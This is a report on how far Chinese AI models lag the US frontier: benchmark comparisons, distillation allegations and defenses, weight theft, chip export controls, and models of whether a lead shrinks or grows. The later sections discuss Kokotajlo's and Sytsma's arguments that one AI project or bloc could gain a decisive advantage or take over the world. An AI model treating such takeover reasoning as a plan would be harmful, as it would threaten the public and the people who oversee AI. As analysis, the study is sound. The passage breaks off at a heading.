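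CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of just over four months. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of a Claude model from April and one from May. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and the May model scored 61 percent.

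### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed both companies' best models overall. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found the model brittle and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but others had the same suspicion. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was at least four months behind, and probably about six.

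scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated K3's lag on two indexes. On a commercial index that gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks (in which the model works through many steps on its own), the lag was about a month and a half. On the ECI it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months, because K3 fell between two OpenAI models from February and March. The ECI is the better measure of general ability, since it adjusts for how hard each benchmark is, but a company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably care more about the other index.

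The American and British governments' testing institutes jointly examined K3's hacking ability. In one test, each model tried to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models managed to run any code they liked in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two best models finished it in six and seven.

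The network had no defenders, so these results overstate what any of the models could do to a well-protected company. K3's overall hacking score is less certain than the other models' scores because it comes from the first test alone. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to compare the models' full abilities, so a member of the public would have had more trouble getting the American models to help.

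Other estimates put the lag in hacking ability at about half a year. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an earlier British estimate of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

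### Lags between American companies

American companies catch up with each other much faster. For each record-setting model, the table shows how long another American company and a Chinese company each took to release a model that scored no more than one point lower. It uses the scores Epoch AI had published by September 1, 2026, for models released up to mid-August.

| Record | Released | Next American company | First Chinese company |
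|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Anthropic, 12 months | Alibaba, 15 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Anthropic, 2 months | DeepSeek, 5 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | xAI, 3 months | Moonshot, 7 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Google, 3 months | Alibaba, 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | OpenAI, 1 month | Alibaba, 6 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Anthropic, 2 months | Moonshot, 7 months |
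| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Anthropic, 2 months | Moonshot, 5 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Anthropic, 3 months | None by mid-August |

The figure of 15 months for GPT-4 differs from the earlier 14 because new results have slightly changed the scores. Most scores are uncertain by two or three points, so any single entry could be wrong by months, but the pattern is clear. No other company matched GPT-4's level of ability for almost a year. Since o1, another American company has matched each record within three and a half months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for only 16 days in the spring of 2025.

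The Chinese models' lags in the table don't show a steady decline. They were about as long for the models of late 2025 as for those of a year earlier, so K3's five-month lag may reflect a lucky release rather than the start of a trend. A constant lag in months can also mean a larger or smaller gap in ability, depending on how fast the leaders are improving.

### The picture at the end of 2026

K3 fell from third on the commercial index in July to ninth by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

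The top American companies have stayed close together. By October 23, Mantell and Stewart reported, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Gemini model had been since February. In November, newer models from the same two leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both on real tasks from the office of Epoch, which compiles the index. Even though they led the index, neither met the standard expected of an employee.

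Which company leads also depends on the skill. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated a separate version of the ECI for each field. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also put Fable 5.1 ahead, by 70 to 67 in coding and 66 to 61 on its general index. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven fields, including chip design, biology and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering.

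Estimates of China's lag at the end of the year differ widely. Ahmed puts it at up to nine months, while a Tsinghua University researcher quoted in the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at two to three months. The article also reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were about 3 percent behind, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

The percentage gap between two models' test scores is a poor measure of how many months apart they are. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, although the models were months apart in overall ability. Such gaps look smaller on easier tests. The two-to-three-month estimate may reflect the kind of published benchmarks on which DeepSeek also appeared to be two months behind. A lag of five to nine months is more plausible for general ability, though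 Chinese models may be much closer in particular skills, such as building websites.

Averages can also hide a wide gap in a dangerous skill such as hacking. CAISI found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics competition but solved 40 percent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5's 73.5 percent.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

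Anthropic gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and made it available to selected organizations in April. The model isn't on the ECI, which requires enough public test results, but scaling01 estimates it would have scored about 161. Anthropic didn't release a model at that level to the public until Claude Fable 5 in June, three and a half months after its staff got access to Mythos Preview.

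The delay changes who seems to have been ahead. OpenAI ranked first on the ECI from December 2025 until June 2026, but its best released model in late February scored 156, and it released nothing at the level of Mythos Preview until April 23. If the February version was already that good, Anthropic may have led for about two months, though nobody outside the companies can tell whether OpenAI also had a better unreleased model.

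Unreleased models can also make China's lag look shorter than it is. Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, according to scaling01's projection. That would be almost nine months after Anthropic announced the model and ten months after its staff could first use it, or about twice K3's measured lag. The projection extends past trends and could be off by several months. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, though scaling01 thinks American companies spend perhaps a month longer on safety tests before a release.

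On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed another ability that public benchmarks had not shown. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before making the announcement, and they are withholding their methods.

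The announcement also suggests that the two companies' unreleased models are close in capability. One company may have made its discovery some weeks before the other, but both had made theirs before the public heard of either. A single case can't show how close the companies usually are, and another developer or a government may have found the same weaknesses earlier without disclosing them.

### A long American tenure with short lags

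As of November 2026, the United States has held first place on the ECI since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. No Chinese model has held the record, although Chinese companies have usually matched each American record within eight months. Some other measures show a closer contest. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which China Daily cites, describes American and Chinese models as having traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025.

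OpenAI's tenure is shorter and less steady, but the contrast with its lag is just as large. Between March 2023 and June 2026, first place changed hands nine times among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sometimes by margins smaller than the error in the scores. OpenAI held it for about 86 percent of that time, but after GPT-4, none of its released models stayed clearly ahead of every rival for five months.

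## How AI capabilities spread to rivals

OpenAI's rivals caught up within months partly because they could read its research, hire its staff and study its products. In 2026 American companies and the US government tried to close several of these routes, especially to China. A shortage of chips may hold rivals back more than any of these efforts, because a rival needs computing power ("compute") to use whatever it learns.

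### Published research, staff and open models

In 2017 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, as Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Talented researchers wanted to build a reputation, so companies that let them publish could recruit more easily. That year Google published the Transformer, the design OpenAI later used for its GPT models.

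Companies have since become more secretive about their best models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or methods. It also hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1. Google initially showed users Gemini's reasoning but quickly stopped, probably because it feared copying, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

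Releasing a model's weights is the fastest way to spread its capabilities, since a rival can run the model the same day, but a company can stop releasing weights whenever it likes. AI companies have gone back and forth on this. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta championed open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also describes Alibaba as leaning toward closed releases, while Baidu had switched from closed to open after DeepSeek's success with R1. In August 2026 Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer, according to Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

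Even when a developer keeps its methods secret, rivals can learn that a result is possible. Google DeepMind at first disclosed little about AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, yet a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

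A rival that knows exactly what to do still needs time to do it. Bostrom pointed out that the originator of an idea may be the only one to have it for a while, even if everyone is free to copy it. In AI, a new training run might take three months, and the leader also makes progress during that time.

People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. California lets employees leave for a direct competitor, which probably helps explain why American companies match each other so quickly. Fewer researchers move from American companies to Chinese ones. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff also move to the leading companies, which can afford to hire the best people from their rivals.

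### How distillation works

In distillation, a company trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the original method, from 2015, the student learned the probability the teacher gave each possible output. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal those probabilities, so a company that wants to copy a rival's model sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

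When one model is trained on another's outputs, the reasoning is often much more useful than the final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with a small Meta model that could solve less than 1 percent of the grade-school math problems it was given. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3 percent, while training on worked solutions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. On harder problems, the worked solutions helped much less, with scores of 12 to 16 percent compared with 11 percent for answers alone.

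A student model can also be too small to match all of its teacher's abilities. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models. R1 solved 80 percent of the problems from a high-school mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 73 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29 percent.

### What American companies and agencies alleged

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI complained to a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, as quoted in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

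Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distillation on a larger scale. The first Alibaba figure below comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, and the second from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

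| Company | Period | Claude exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | More than 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added together. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

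In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI said in a joint advisory that distillation was the core of the strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

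Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

### The replies, and how much distillation helped

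China rejected the accusation against Moonshot and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). Alibaba did not respond when the state-run Global Times asked about the June allegation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry expert who called that allegation an attempt to "kick away the ladder."

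A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, joked that his company must have set a world record if it had distilled Fable 5 and trained K3 in fifteen days (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). He counted from July 1, but Anthropic had first released Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot had about five weeks, which is still very little time. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, concluded that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 (Lambert, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also said the evidence was lacking. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions one distillation case that involved a model of Fable's class, so someone apparently did try to distill such a model.

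The other campaigns had more time to have an effect. Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments). The examples used to train Olmo 3 to answer questions contain about 20 billion. He thought the collected data could meaningfully improve a model but doubted it was crucial. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise considers distillation useful but far from the main reason for Chinese companies' progress.

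The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so anyone distilling Claude would get few examples to learn from. But the American government also accuses Z.ai of distillation, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. K3's weakness could just as well come from what Moonshot chose to train it on.

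The best estimate of how much distillation matters may come from DeepSeek's own researchers. In October 2026 they reportedly expected their lag to grow from between three and six months to nine months if they lost all access to American models (The News International, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026). That would mean distillation shortens their lag by three to six months. They may not have used it as heavily as MiniMax or Alibaba, so the figure for other companies could be higher.

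### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

Distillation alone usually leaves the student weaker than its teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that small students performed worse than their teacher, and that the gap was wider for smaller students. After training, a student's first attempt at a problem was also never as good as the best of many attempts it could have made before training. The training had mostly made the student more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

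A student model can outperform its teacher if it also learns from its own successes and failures. *Dr. OPD* (2026) describes a method that uses the correctness of the student's answers to select which of the teacher's signals it follows. On mathematics tests, students trained this way outscored teachers of the same size. Lambert believes something similar happened at Anthropic, where a mid-sized Claude Sonnet model learned so well from the larger Opus that it was for a time the company's best model.

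But the leading companies also train their models by trial and error, and they have more compute for it. By the time a distilled model surpasses the one it learned from, the company that made the original has usually built a better one. Epoch AI therefore thinks a rival can overtake the leader only by finding new methods or improving its data faster, though catching up through distillation helps it do so.

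A rival also has to wait for access to a model before it can start distilling it, and a developer can deny everyone that access by keeping its best model to itself. In July 2026 policymakers in Washington were debating how tightly to control access to the best American models (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

### Attempts to stop distillation

Anthropic looks for accounts that send thousands of similar questions about one skill, and it shares what it finds with other developers and cloud companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic also stopped users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, since such edits could help them extract Claude's reasoning.

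The three American agencies want companies to go further and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This can work. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a model's reasoning before showing it to the user, and student models trained on the rewritten reasoning did worse. Just telling the model to write in obscure language had almost no effect. But a company might also give altered answers to honest customers it wrongly suspects.

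The defenses seem to have had some effect. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because distillation had become harder, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete stop to distillation would be a temporary setback, and that small independent companies would suffer most because larger ones like ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

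Labs are unlikely to stop distillation completely. Resellers can replace banned accounts, and a rival may not need the strongest model as a teacher. Lambert reports that a smaller model is often easier to learn from than the strongest one. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that even a teacher weaker than the student can help early in training. A Chinese company cut off from Claude could therefore turn to open-weight models, which their developers can't withdraw after release.

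The law offers American companies little help. A Chinese legal specialist told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which is why the companies lobbied the government instead of suing. A presidential memorandum of June 5 told agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter warning against broad restrictions on distillation, which the whole industry uses. The administration had held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing, even though a government panel had approved the blacklisting (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

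### Theft of trade secrets and model weights

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. He was starting an AI company in China while still working for Google, and he told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The documents might have saved his engineers years of design work, but the engineers would still have needed someone to manufacture the chips, just as the Soviet Union still needed plutonium after Klaus Fuchs described the bomb to it.

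A thief who steals a model's weights has much less left to do, since running the finished model only requires enough chips. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 3 trillion parameters take up 3 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online.

Stolen weights are also more useful than any number of purchased answers. The thief can remove the model's safeguards and distill it by the original method, because someone with the weights can see every probability the model assigns. A thief who stole Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic's staff first got it could have used it before any of Anthropic's customers did.

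A model's stolen weights do not contain the training data, the training software or the knowledge of the people who built it. A thief who wants a better model has to develop it or steal again, much as the Soviet computer industry kept following IBM's designs. Unlike an IBM manual, however, a stolen model might help with the research.

AI developers probably cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models' weights. Researchers at RAND reached that conclusion in 2024 after listing 38 ways to steal weights, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said much the same about his own company. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need more time and be easier to notice. The limit would help less against an insider who can work slowly.

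### Antitrust action and national champions

Antitrust authorities have investigated several AI companies, but mostly over how they sell their products or over older businesses. The US government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had given the company new competition. But he ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts for distributing Gemini. The case took almost five years to reach that decision, and no AI developer since 2023 has kept a clear lead for even half that long.

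The Justice Department has also opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, according to a photo caption in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). In December 2025, the European Commission opened two cases, one over Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp and one over Google's use of publishers' content for AI. These cases could help smaller companies find customers or get paid for their data, but they were not attempts to make a leading developer share its models the way the 1956 decree made AT&T share its patents.

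A government that sees AI as a contest with another country has reasons to avoid such an order, which could give an American developer's methods to its Chinese competitors. Breaking up the leading developer might also slow it down when officials want it to go faster. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the Federal Trade Commission to review its earlier investigations for legal theories that might burden AI innovation. The June 2026 memorandum on distillation went further by enlisting the government to protect the leading developers from imitation.

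The national contest can also give a government reason to want several AI companies. When it buys AI for its armed forces, it gets better terms if companies compete for the contract, and it can switch if one of them refuses to cooperate. European governments have less reason to protect the leading AI companies, which are mostly American, but their orders apply mainly to business in Europe, and they risk retaliation. When the European Commission fined Google over its advertising business in September 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs.

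### Why knowledge is not enough without compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, not for training the models they release. A company with a tenth of the compute can run only a tenth as many experiments of the same size, or has to test its ideas on smaller models. Smaller tests are less reliable because some methods that work well in a small model fail in a large one. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to pay to find out what works, despite copying the leaders' ideas.

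Distillation makes up for part of a follower's compute shortage, because the leader's chips produce the training examples. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold. If it cut the need to a quarter, a follower that started with a tenth of the compute it needed would still need two and a half times what it had. Distillation helps least with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts, and the follower's model has to generate its own.

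Chinese companies have got around the controls on chip exports by renting American chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for a Chinese company to use a cluster abroad equivalent to roughly 750 or more Nvidia H100 chips. It also requires new licenses for selling advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Moonshot recently canceled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Moonshot's average lag behind the frontier would therefore grow by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.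 Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may slip to 2027 for the same reason.

Shortages also push companies to use their chips more efficiently. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs like models three or four times as large. Epoch AI doubts that such efficiency gains can make up for a tenfold gap, because the leaders also look for them and can copy whatever Chinese companies publish.

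A rival that matches the leader's best model still needs chips to run its own. If each copy needs the same hardware, a company with a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies to write software, search for flaws in other people's networks or do AI research. Benchmarks test one copy at a time, so they do not measure this part of the lead.

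## Models of when a lead shrinks or grows

A leader's rivals can copy what it knows, but the leader can also use that knowledge to move further ahead. The second process could be unusually strong in AI, because a developer with a better AI model and more chips can run many copies of it to do AI research. Whether the lead shrinks or grows depends on which process is faster. Kokotajlo tried to work this out with a simple model in 2019 and withdrew his main argument about a year and a half later. In 2026 Sytsma built a more elaborate model for RAND. About half of its simulated leads end in overwhelming economic dominance, though that share depends heavily on one assumption.

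### Thirty years ahead at industrial speed

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's forecast of a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that even without a sudden jump, there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo drew his evidence from military history. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has about a 90 percent chance of winning. Kokotajlo guessed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. A country thirty years ahead of all its contemporaries could therefore have conquered them. No country ever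 gained such a lead, because several great powers always stayed close enough to keep each other in check.

If progress runs ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as thirty years used to. At a hundred times the speed, that change takes less than four months. Kokotajlo thought that leads of a few months to three years were fairly common in technology. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since they depend on people. Britain had failed to keep its machinery secret because it had to stop leaks from a whole economy for decades, while an AI company would only have to guard one organization for a few years.

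The thirty-year figure is a guess from a thought experiment. One reader of the post objected that the Germany of 1939 relied on trade and transport links that did not exist in 1910. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered Western Europe before its economy collapsed and used the resources there. The reader answered that its tanks would have run out of fuel first, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. Another reader pointed out that an AI project with a big lead is like a single company from the future, whereas Kokotajlo's examples were whole countries with armies and factories. This objection seems more serious, because a company with the AI of three years from now would still have only today's weapons until it built better ones.

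### Christiano's replies

Christiano had long thought that a small group would do better to sell its technology than to hoard it. In the comments he added that the income pays for chips, data and access to other companies' inventions. A company that hoards its technology has only its investors' money to spend, so it should fall behind.

Kokotajlo pointed out that investors can be patient. DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. But he accepted that relying on patient investors would be harder if AI were expanding the economy very quickly. If the world economy doubled every year while a secretive project's budget stayed the same, the project's share of world spending would fall to an eighth of its original size in three years.

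Wei Dai, another participant, suggested that a company could get around the problem by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI companies have since done this with their closed models, although rivals can use distillation to learn a good deal from the answers alone. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project.

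Christiano also doubted that a few brilliant people's secrets would matter as much as computing power, energy and data. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would need a large share of the world's spending, and he would call such a project a coalition of states. Another reader pointed out that a project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double almost seventeen times to match the rest of the world. A country with a quarter of the world's output would need fewer than two doublings. Since Kokotajlo took his thirty years from the most powerful countries, a company would presumably need a much longer lead. The leading AI developers now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, but each tenfold increase in spending removes only three or four doublings.

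Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population when he landed in Mexico, and ruled it three years later. But Cortés won with the help of tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic that killed many of his opponents, not by outgrowing the Aztec Empire. The case is better evidence that a small group can take over a divided society than that a short technological lead can defeat a united one.

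Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about countries than about companies. Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo later explained that he was imagining a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism, without a war between the two.

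### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In January 2021 Kokotajlo published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had found that his own argument mistakenly treated a lead measured in ideas as a lead measured in time. He said none of his critics had noticed the mistake.

When research speeds up, a lead can grow when measured in ideas but shrink when measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The follower is one year behind, because it needs that long to know as much as the leader knows now. Then research speeds up tenfold, and most of the new ideas are public. Each year both sides gain 900 public ideas, the leader adds 100 secret ones of its own, and the follower adds 90. After a year, the gap has grown from 100 ideas to 110. But the follower now gains 990 ideas a year, so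 it needs only 110/990 of a year, or about six weeks, to cover the gap, down from a year.

The result is different if each side builds only on its own ideas. Suppose a project finds new ideas faster the more it already has, so that its stock doubles every year. If the leader starts with 200 ideas and the follower with 100, three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp. The distance between them grows, but the car that entered three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead. Public research helps both projects equally, like a strong wind pushing both cars.

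The correction matters because Kokotajlo's argument depended on the lead staying the same length in time while the lead required for conquest got shorter. At industrial speed, a one-year lead is a thirtieth of the thirty years he thought necessary. At ten times that speed, the requirement falls to three years. If each side relies on its own ideas, the lead is still one year, or a third of what the leader needs. If nearly all ideas are public, the lead falls to about a tenth of a year, which is still only about a thirtieth of what the leader needs. Kokotajlo wrote that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

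He nevertheless thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage. He also still expected spying to lag behind research, though he was unsure whether this would be enough to offset the shrinking of the lead. Whether a lead shrinks or grows therefore depends heavily on the share of ideas that developers keep secret. AI companies are becoming more secretive, which makes the case in which each side builds on its own ideas more realistic, but rivals still learn a good deal from each other.

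### Sytsma's model of economic dominance

Kokotajlo's model doesn't include an economy. Sytsma adds one, with a leading and a following bloc of countries, in a world where AI can replace people in any job. A lead becomes a decisive economic advantage when it reinforces itself so strongly that the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model tracks gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, *x*, is how much more productive the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy, and the hardware gap, *h*, is how much more equipment it has for running AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader is ahead by a factor of about 2, and 4.6 means it is ahead by a factor of about 100.

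The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once this has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change at these yearly rates:

change in *x* = λx × *x* + β × *z*

change in *z* = ρ × *x* + λz × *z*

The parameter λx measures how the technology gap affects its own growth. If λx is negative, the follower copies the leader and catches up. At −0.14, for instance, the gap halves about every five years. If λx is positive, the leader's better AI speeds up its research enough that the gap widens by itself. λz is the equivalent parameter for the deployment gap. Sytsma assumes that it is always negative, because the follower adopts AI too and the leader eventually runs out of new uses.

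The other two parameters connect the gaps. A bloc that uses AI widely collects data and experience that improve its technology (β), and better technology makes it worthwhile to use AI more widely (ρ). This loop can overpower diffusion even when both gaps would shrink if left alone. With λx and λz both negative, the lead grows if

βρ > λx × λz.

Suppose each gap would shrink at 20 percent a year on its own, so that λx and λz are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and both gaps eventually grow at 10 percent a year. At that rate, a twofold lead becomes a fourfold one in about seven years.

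A shortage of hardware changes the loop. When chips, data centers or electricity run short, the leader cannot use all the AI it would like to, which slows its learning. But its higher income also lets it buy more hardware than the follower, which it uses to run more AI, learn more and earn more. If investment responds quickly to productivity, this loop produces a growing lead when

βμ > λx × (λh + μ),

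where μ is the effect of the income gap on hardware investment and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap would change on its own. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.1, the lead grows once β is above 0.2. If μ is 0.03, β would have to be above 1.1, which is more than the highest value Sytsma considers. So the loop depends on very heavy investment. Sytsma chose the upper limit of 0.1 to represent a bloc that puts about 10 percent of its national income into AI infrastructure every year, as it might in a war.

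### What the simulations found

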